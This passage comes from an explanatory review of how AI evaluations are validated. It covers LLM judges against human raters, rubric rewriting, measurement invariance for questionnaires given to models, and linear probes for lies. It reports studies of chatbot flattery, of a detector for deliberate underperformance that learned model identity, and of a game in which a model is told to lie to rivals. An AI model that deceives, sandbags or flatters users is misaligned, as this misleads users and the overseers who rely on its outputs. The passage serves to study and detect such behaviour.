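Mukherjee and colleagues describe the same disagreement as an angle. Suppose a person gives three answers scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a judge gives them 0, 2 and 1. Both have an average of 1. Subtracting it leaves two lists, (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), which we can picture as arrows in three-dimensional space. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(-1)(-1) + (0)(1) + (1)(0)}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

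so the arrows are 60° apart. The cosine is simply the correlation between the two sets of scores. (The researchers ignore its sign.) With 1,182 answers the arrows have 1,182 dimensions, but the calculation is the same. An angle of 0° means that the two raters move up and down together perfectly, and 90° means that their scores are unrelated.

The angle ignores how much of the scale a rater uses. A judge that gave the three answers 1, 1.5 and 2 would be at 0° from the person, even though its scores cover half the range. This matters because judges tend to bunch their scores together, which is easy to mistake for the whole problem. On a separate set of community health questions, the researchers trained three open models on human ratings. The models' scores varied about a third as much as the human scores before training and slightly more than them afterward. But the angle hardly changed, staying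 at 87° to 88°, close to the 88.8° that shuffled scores would give. The models had learned to use more of the scale but had learned little about which answers people preferred.

### A fair comparison with people

Many validation studies compare a judge with the average of several annotators, and compare the annotators with one another in pairs. This favors the judge, because individual annotators' slips partly cancel in an average, which makes it easier to predict than any single annotator. Suppose a judge correlates at $r$ with each annotator, and the annotators correlate at $\rho$ with one another. If their scores are equally spread out, the judge's correlation with the average of $k$ annotators is

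$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

For task quality, $r$ is 0.418 and $\rho$ is 0.474. With three annotators, the formula gives 0.519, the same value Mukherjee and colleagues found in their data. Comparing that with the 0.474 between two people would make the judges look better than humans, even though the judges haven't changed.

The researchers therefore left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

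| Rubric | Left-out person | One judge | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 56.4° | 60.7° | 51.2° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 64.4° | 75.4° | 67.6° |
| Hallucinations | 63.8° | 73.1° | 65.5° |

In this comparison, where smaller angles are better, a typical judge is worse than a person on all three rubrics, by about 4° on task quality and 9° to 11° on the other two.

### Why more judges don't solve the problem

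Averaging five judges helps. The panel does better than a person on task quality and closes most of the gap on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, though comparing five judges with one person favors the panel. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would have slightly larger angles than a person on those last two rubrics, at 66.5° and 64.6° respectively.

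That estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that each additional judge improves the average by a constant fraction of what the previous judge added. The averaging formula implies that the improvements shrink more slowly and that the angles would level off at about 65° and 61°, so a very large panel might do as well as one person on the first rubric and better on the second.

But a panel that can match one person may still be applying a different standard. Averaging removes the errors that are peculiar to each judge and keeps whatever the judges have in common. We can estimate how closely the common view of unlimited judges would match the common view of unlimited people:

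$$\frac{r_{JP}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\, r_{PP}}}$$

Here $r_{JP}$ is the correlation between a judge and a person, $r_{JJ}$ between two judges, and $r_{PP}$ between two people. If judges and people were all rating the same property and differed only by independent errors, the result would be 1. With the correlations in the first table, it is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise these figures, because they are already the values for an unlimited panel.

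The difference between judge–judge and judge–person agreement varied greatly by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in English. On all seven of its datasets with graded scales, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. One of the judges was Jev, the detector that disagreed with MASK's reference judge over whether continuing a false draft counts as lying. Although Jev is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time when Jev was most confident and wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

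However, judges that agree more with one another than with people aren't always worse than people. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. On one dataset of long answers, the judges agreed with the human labels at 0.46, while the human raters agreed with their colleagues' average at 0.39. On essays by people learning English, the figures were 0.18 for the judges and 0.50 for the human raters. Telling these two cases apart requires measuring agreement among people as well.

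The human raters used each benchmark's original guidelines, while the judges used rubrics that the researchers had written from those guidelines. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all the language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten rating conventions could explain this. For example, a professional grader of learners' essays may know how many small mistakes to forgive, but a judge can't learn that from a rubric that doesn't mention it.

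### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a rubric is unclear, an obvious remedy is to rewrite the unclear clauses. Han and Kim tested whether this also brings the judges' ratings closer to people's. They used five judges from three companies and three datasets that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogue (USR).

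The researchers first had a language model split each rubric into separate clauses. The five judges applied every clause to a small set of practice items, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. The editor, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of the clauses in each rubric and at most five. It saw the items the judges disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. Where possible, the researchers added examples that all the judges had passed or all had failed.

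Almost any edit to a rubric might help just by adding detail, so Han and Kim also made a control version of each rubric. For this version, the editor followed the same instructions and rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from the less disputed ones.

| Dataset | Change in judges' alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people from the original rubric |
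|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits had almost no effect on alpha, so the increase came from choosing the disputed clauses. But the judges' ranking of the summaries came no closer to the experts'. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard the researchers set in advance.

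The likely reason is that disagreement among judges shows where a rubric is unclear, but not which edit would match what the annotators meant. Suppose three judges count an honest mistake as "deceptive" and two don't. An editor might respond by adding "Any false report is deceptive" to the rubric. All five judges would then agree on D1 (the statement is false). But if the annotators meant D2 (the system represents the statement as false), the two judges that had been right about honest mistakes would now be wrong. If the editor had instead added "An honest mistake is not deceptive", the judges would have agreed just as well with one another and better with the annotators.

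The evidence for this is only suggestive. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the control clauses, though each difference could be due to chance. The SummEval result is also compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.02 in agreement with experts. HealthBench was a weak test because the edits affected only 5 of its 34 criteria and 15% of its items. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may interpret each other's wording more consistently than other models would.

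### Criteria that sound alike

It is sometimes possible to see which criterion a judge is using. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five language models read interviews with mathematics teachers and, for each remark, wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences using ready-made criteria from Amazon's cloud service. Trained evaluators rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The next table shows three of the largest differences between the judge's scores and the evaluators', all converted to a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's scores are for "faithfulness", and the evaluators' are averages over their three criteria.

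| Remark | Gist of the model's interpretation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | The speaker was frustrated that the system was unreliable | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

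In the first two rows, the judge faulted the interpretation for adding something the speaker hadn't said. The human raters valued the same addition because they were rating how well a sentence captured what the speaker meant. Under Amazon's definition of faithfulness, the judge is supposed to penalize unsupported information, while the human raters' rubric rewards implied meanings "beyond the literal text". The judge may have been applying its criterion strictly, in which case the researchers would need to change the rubric rather than the judge.

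The last row looks more like an ordinary error. The remark doesn't mention extensive experience, so unless the surrounding conversation did, the interpretation is unfaithful by the judge's own definition. Han and colleagues think the judge was rewarding sentences that stayed on the speaker's topic.

The judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score on another criterion, "coherence", which makes that criterion useless for telling good interpretations from bad ones. These examples don't show how often current judges make such mistakes, because the researchers chose extreme cases and the judge is now an old model. But they do show why a judge's explanations are worth reading. In the first two rows, the scores show that the judge and the people disagreed, but only the explanations show what the judge objected to.

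### Items with more than one right label

So far, each validation has assumed that a rater has one label in mind for each item. On borderline items, a person may find two labels equally defensible and pick one because the form requires it. A model judge may treat the same two labels as equally defensible and pick the other. An ordinary agreement score counts this as a disagreement, even though the person and the model assessed the item the same way.

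This can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose a company has 100 comments, of which 60 are plainly fine, 20 are plainly toxic and 20 could go either way. (The numbers are invented.)

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the 60 fine comments | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Label for the 20 toxic comments | Toxic | Toxic | 15 toxic, 5 fine |
| Labels they would accept for the 20 borderline comments | Either | Either | Fine only |
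| Label they pick for those 20 if they must choose | Fine | Toxic | Fine |
| Agreement with people on a single label | | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement with people on all acceptable labels | | 100% | 75% |

A company that validates its judge in the usual way will choose Judge B. If the company then uses Judge B to hold back every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, it will catch only 15 of the 40 it should hold back. Judge A's labels would catch all 40.

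The remedy builds on the valid response sets that Guerdan and colleagues proposed for scoring a model's labels. The evaluator asks both people and model judges for every label they consider reasonable, rather than just one, and compares the two sets. This takes people longer. An evaluator who already has single labels can collect both single labels and full sets for about 100 items, and use them to estimate how raters choose one label from several they find reasonable. Better still, the evaluator can remove the problem by offering a "maybe" option and explaining in the instructions when to use it.

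In experiments on 11 rating tasks, with several commercial models as judges, the judges that scored best on the usual agreement measures were as much as 31% worse at filtering content or estimating how common a property was than judges chosen by comparing sets of labels. The models also differed in how they handled borderline items. When they rated the fluency of summaries and gave the negative label, the chance that they would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 10% to 53%.

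Those experiments used existing human ratings, which recorded only one label per person, so the researchers had to simulate which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The new method had a small advantage when they assumed that people rarely found a second label acceptable, and the advantage grew as they assumed this was more common. The practical gain for an evaluator therefore depends on how many items are borderline, which an ordinary set of labels doesn't show.

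### A judge that matches its annotators

Model judges sometimes agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or inventing a personal life. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a response breaks a particular requirement. Six annotators checked 90 responses in total, with two annotators labeling each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators, compared with 0.76 between annotators.

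This is good evidence that the judge could replace one of the annotators on responses like these, at least for estimating an overall rate. Unlike agreement among judges, it includes a comparison with people, and both the judge and the annotators were compared with individual labels rather than an average. But an overall kappa can be high even when the judge is consistently wrong about one kind of response. Suppose 5 of the 90 responses contained subtle flattery that both annotators noticed and the judge missed. These errors would affect only 10 of the 180 comparisons between the judge and a person, but a developer who used the judge on a model that often flatters people subtly would get a violation rate that was much too low.

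Huang and colleagues checked for errors of this kind with 180 more responses, 20 for each of nine requirements. The table shows the kappas for four requirements and for all nine together.

| Requirement | Two people | The judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| No invented personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| No claims to have emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| No undue deference to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 |
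| No flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| All nine | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The individual figures are rough because there were only twenty responses per requirement. Still, two other judge models also fell well short of the annotators on flattery, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.33. A judge can fairly easily see that a chatbot has claimed to have a sister, but to recognize flattery it has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved.

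The consequences depend on how people use the score. When Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with either of the other two, the ranking of the 26 chatbots in their study hardly changed, even though one replacement had a kappa of only 0.44 with the annotators across all nine requirements. A judge that flags too many responses from every chatbot can still rank them correctly, but its scores would be a poor basis for saying that a chatbot flatters users in 10% of its replies.

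In the second study, the annotators also worked from the same rubric text as the judge. Their agreement with the judge shows that they apply the text similarly, but not that the text expresses what its designers meant. The rubric prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as having feelings. If a user writes that their father has died and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry", a literal reader could count that as a violation. If the annotators and the judge all do, the item counts as agreement when kappa is calculated. Someone would still have to ask the psychologists who advised on the rubric whether they meant to prohibit such replies. They may have wanted to prevent chatbots from claiming to love their users, and may never have considered condolences.

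## Whether the same test item measures the same thing in people and models

Researchers can also question a model directly, often with a questionnaire or exam written for people, and score its answers. A model that agrees with "I enjoy taking risks" gets a point towards "risk-seeking", just as a person would. But the two points mean the same thing only if the item relates to risk-seeking in the same way in models as in people. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*.

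*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares ignoring this condition to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

### Pattern, loadings and intercepts

Take some people and some models that all have exactly the same level of a trait. If measurement invariance holds, knowing which respondents are models doesn't help to predict their answers. In symbols, where $X$ is the answers, $\eta$ the level of the trait and $g$ the group,

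$$F(X \mid \eta, g) = F(X \mid \eta)$$

Researchers usually check this in steps, using a factor model in which an item's expected score is an intercept plus a loading times the trait level.

| Step | What must match in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Which traits the test separates, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the trait goes with other things |
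| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

Even if the loadings match, the intercepts may differ. A chatbot could be as sociable as a given person and still score two points lower on "I like to go to parties", because it can't go to any. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore requires the third step before anyone compares average human and model scores. (Answers from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, so strictly the *thresholds* must match, meaning the levels of the trait at which respondents move from one answer to the next.)

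Suppose an honesty questionnaire has three items, each with an intercept of 3 in both groups. The average level of honesty is 1 among the people and 1.5 among the models. (The numbers are invented.)

| Item | Loading, people | Loading, models | Average score, people | Average score, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I admit my mistakes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| I give unwelcome news | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.60 | 3.30 |
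| I never exaggerate | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.40 | 4.35 |
| All three | | | 3.60 | 3.60 |

People and models have equal averages but different levels of honesty. Measuring the models' honesty in different units wouldn't make the loadings match, because they are in the ratio 4:3:2 for people and 1:2:9 for models. The equality also depends on the choice of items, since without the third item the averages would be 3.70 and about 3.23.

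Such coincidences are easy to produce. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on one standard personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. The test includes reversed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages 3, which is within the human range.

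Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop new tests for them. Their argument better supports the narrower rule that nobody should read a model's score as a measure of a human trait before checking invariance. An exam can still show how many exam questions a model gets right, and they accept that such comparisons can tell us about capabilities. They also warn that invariance may fail between models. For example, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training a model on legal questions could raise its "general intelligence" score well above that of a model that is better at chemistry.

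### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Researchers can also use reversed items to separate a trait from a habit of answering. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, an ordinary item is "I worry about things" and a reversed one is "I keep my cool".

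They assume that each answer combines a trait $\theta$ with a bias $b$ towards one end of the scale. If the midpoint is $m$, a respondent's average answers to ordinary and reversed items should be

$$\text{ordinary} = \theta + b \qquad \text{reversed} = 2m - \theta + b$$

On a five-point scale, a worrier with $\theta = 4$ and no bias averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. A respondent with $\theta = 3$ and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. So the two averages should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

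| Trait | Correlation, people | Correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

From these figures, Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Leaving out reversed items that contain a negation also makes little difference.

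This result is about *differences* between models. If all 56 were equally conscientious, only bias could make their answers differ, and the correlation would still be positive. But the models' trait estimates cluster near the middle of the scale on every trait, which is unexpected for systems that companies train to be agreeable and careful.

A test without reversed items hides the problem. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks, the models' answers looked most consistent on those with few or no reversed items, where Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how strongly answers to a test's items correlate, was between 0.85 and 0.96. On tests with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, consistency fell to about zero. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single dimension explains 47.1% of the variation among 50 models on 45 human questionnaires.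 The percentage doesn't show whether that dimension is a real trait or a shared habit of answering.

The ten commercial models, which Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the open models. Across the tests with enough ordinary and reversed items, their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The correlation between ordinary and reversed items was still positive across the commercial models, though ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

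### Models that answer as particular people

Some researchers ask a model to answer as a particular person instead. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real survey participants, such as their earlier answers, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf.

One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, grouped the items into the same five traits as the human data, however much information it received. The other three did so only under some conditions. Every comparison between people and their simulated versions failed the second step, which requires equal loadings. Loadings differed significantly for more than half the items, and the simulated loadings were often stronger. Zhang and Ma estimated loadings from a network of relations among the items rather than by the usual factor analysis. Two groups could therefore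 have the same openness score because of different items, as in the honesty example.

With a second questionnaire and another group of participants, fewer than half the items differed. But the human answers to that questionnaire didn't fall neatly into five traits either.

### A questionnaire written for models

The problem may be only that the questions are about people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. About half of the rating items Contreras wrote were reversed. The answers formed five factors, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

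Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all of them on the same five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about which models had more of each property.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
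| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges could tell which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. With only 25 models, a moderate correlation on a single factor remains possible, but the confidence interval for the average across factors is −0.07 to 0.18.

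The first row matters for anyone who uses one model to validate another's answers. A developer who compared self-reported responsiveness only with the judges' ratings would find a respectable 0.53, and would need human raters to discover that the true figure might be 0.18. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04) in a single uncorrected test. The self-reports also depended on the format. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies with multiple-choice scenarios, the resulting ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one.

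### Defining a concept and using it

The same problem arises when exams are used to test understanding. A teacher can ask a few questions about haikus and conclude that a student knows what a haiku is, even though the student could get many other questions wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways.

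Suppose every person who misunderstands haikus thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. One question about the middle line would then identify all of them. A model might answer that question correctly and still accept any short poem about nature as a haiku. If no person has ever made that mistake, exam writers have had no reason to test for it.

More formally, let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the ways in which people interpret a concept, including the correct one, $f^*$. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in $\mathcal{F}_h$ and who answers them all correctly must hold $f^*$. In other words, it contains enough separating cases to rule out every rival that people actually hold. If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that models may have, the same questions are a valid test for models if

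$$\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$$

A test item would measure the same thing in people and models if every misunderstanding found in models were one that people also have. Mancoridis and colleagues use "potemkin", after the fake villages of the Russian story, for a case in which a model passes the keystone but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The next table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

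| Task | Published failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The first published rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this inflates the numbers and halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first.

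The post's better objection is that no people took the test. Students memorize definitions too, and someone can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is without being able to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required correct answers about several examples as well as a definition, and the models did only modestly better on further examples. That is good evidence that a definition is a poor test of these models. To show that it is a better test of people, someone would have to give people the same tasks.

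The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tests ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a task similar to a smaller part of the study, with different concepts. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later has to say which it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with themselves was 0.78 in 2025. In the follow-up, it was 0.89 for examples and 0.67 for non-examples, which is no clear improvement.

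However, a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

*KLEAR* (2026) uses another method to separate knowing facts from applying them. Its Korean questions require progressively more application of the same knowledge. Even when given the facts, the eight models answered between 62.7% and 94.3% of the questions at the most demanding level correctly. The gap between knowing and applying therefore persists in some recent models and has nearly closed in the best of them.

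### How much invariance to demand

Strict invariance often fails between groups of people too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a widely used index of "emancipative" values, such as support for personal choice and equality, in which only one part of the index worked the same way across countries. Rejecting every test that fails strict invariance would rule out much of cross-cultural psychology.

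*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that such failures needn't mean that people understand the questions differently, and attributes much of the effect to arithmetic. If half of a country's respondents say yes to an item, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% say yes, the variance is only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so the item can't vary much with anything else. Its loading can therefore differ between countries even if everyone reads it the same way.

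Their weaker condition is that scores should relate to other variables as theory predicts. A risk-taking score, for instance, should predict risky choices in each country. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, object that this isn't enough. If one city's thermometer reads two degrees too high, its readings still rise in summer and fall in winter, but they can make that city look warmer than another when it isn't. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, also reject treating a set of values as an index, whose components needn't correlate, and say that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason for doing so.

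The dispute hardly matters for models' descriptions of themselves, because these descriptions fail even the weaker condition. Contreras tested the most obvious prediction, that self-reports should match behavior, and found almost no relation between the two. The result from Meyer and colleagues is also unlikely to be a statistical artifact. Answers crowded at one end of a scale can weaken a correlation, but they wouldn't normally turn −0.7 into +0.7.

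Didenko and colleagues instead look for a stable ranking. They had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in 225 short scenarios. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the topic, role, language or sampling settings changed, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. But a habit of answering could also produce a stable ranking. The choice that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it, and the option order was fixed in the main experiment, so a model that favored second options would rank high under every condition. The researchers found no substantial effect of option order in a pilot, though they didn't record the size of the effect. They plan a rerun with the options swapped.

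In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose tracking progress in simulating people instead. They check whether personality changes with age in a simulated population as it does in a real one, and find that the match improves as the descriptions of the simulated people become more detailed. Zhang and Ma likewise found that relations between traits and other measures were most lifelike when the models had plenty of relevant information about each person. A researcher might reasonably use such answers to decide which relations to study in real people, but using them to compare the average openness of two countries would still require the loadings and intercepts to match.

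## What a concept probe detects

Models' answers about themselves predict their behavior poorly, so researchers also look for evidence in their activations. A probe takes little compute to run, doesn't depend on the model answering truthfully, and might detect a lie that can't be detected from the text. But researchers fit the probe to labeled examples, so it may learn any difference between the examples with one label and the rest.

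### Fitting and scoring a probe

As a model processes text, each layer revises the list of numbers that stands for each token. Researchers choose a layer and record one such list, $h$, for every labeled response. It might be the list for the last token, or the average over all the tokens. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

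The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average list for honest responses from the average list for deceptive ones. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two, with averages of (4, 2) for deceptive responses and (1, 1) for honest ones. The weights would be 3 and 1. Ignoring the constant $b$, a new response with activations (3, 2) would score 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, and one with (1, 2) would score 5. *Logistic regression*, which is more common, uses the weights that make the known labels most probable, where the probability of "deceptive" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

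Researchers usually report a probe's *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. If two deceptive responses score 9 and 5 and two honest ones score 6 and 2, the deceptive response scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 0 means it is exactly backward.

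AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a good AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one set of lies well but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

### Two scores with a perfect AUROC

Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show what a probe measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with a target property $T$ and a nuisance attribute $N$, a different property that may be correlated with $T$. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes the service, and let $N$ be the same for the food. One probe's score is $T$, and another's is $T + \alpha N$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The table uses $\alpha = 0.8$.

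| Review | $T$ | $N$ | Score $T$ | Score $T + 0.8N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On either score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1, and every review that criticizes it gets at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even on a test set that contains all four kinds of review.

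With a threshold of 0.9, both scores also give every review the right label. The difference between them matters if someone reads the score as an amount. If a restaurant hired a better cook, its average "service" score would rise even though its waiters hadn't changed. Real activations are also noisy, so the contribution from food would push some reviews over the threshold.

Klein tested for this by editing the text. The restaurant reviews came with human-written edits that changed the opinion of the food and left the opinion of the service alone. For each probe, Klein calculated

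$$\text{nuisance effect} = \frac{\text{average change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average score gap between } T = 1 \text{ and } T = 0}$$

For the score $T + 0.8N$, this is 0.8. Klein repeated the test in three other settings and with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the fitting data, the target and the nuisance attribute agreed 90% of the time. The next table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

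| Target | Nuisance attribute | Nuisance effect, Qwen | Nuisance effect, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Contains a negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | Written in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

When only the food sentence changed, some Qwen probes' scores moved most of the way from "good service" to "bad service" or back. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded fully when the opinion of the service changed, so testing only that kind of change would not have revealed the problem.

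As the last row shows, the probes depend on the first person because Klein sampled the fitting data so that "I" appeared more often in negative reviews. In ordinary product reviews, people write "I" about as often when they are pleased as when they are annoyed.

When Klein fitted the probes to data in which the two attributes were uncorrelated, the average effect fell to within 0.08 of zero in three settings. For food on Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28, though individual scores still moved by more than that in both directions.

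If a developer can't get such data, choosing the probe differently also helps. Klein picked the probe that best ranked the reviews in which the two opinions conflicted, instead of the one with the best overall AUROC. On Qwen, this reduced the food effect from 0.69 to 0.54, or to 0.34 when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the food direction. AUROC fell by about 0.01 in each case.

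These remedies work only for a nuisance attribute that someone has thought of. The edits are also imperfect. Two judge models often disagreed about them, and Klein used only those that both accepted, which left 86 of the 210 food edits.

A detector's success can come almost entirely from an unnoticed attribute other than the one it is meant to detect. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector designed to use a numerical summary of a model's text to catch deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of the cases when the deceptive and honest answers came from a mix of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model wrote the answer.

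### Truth and the prescribed answer

The most extreme correlation is complete agreement, which Jayabahu (2026) calls *perfect aliasing* in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite bit.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
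|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

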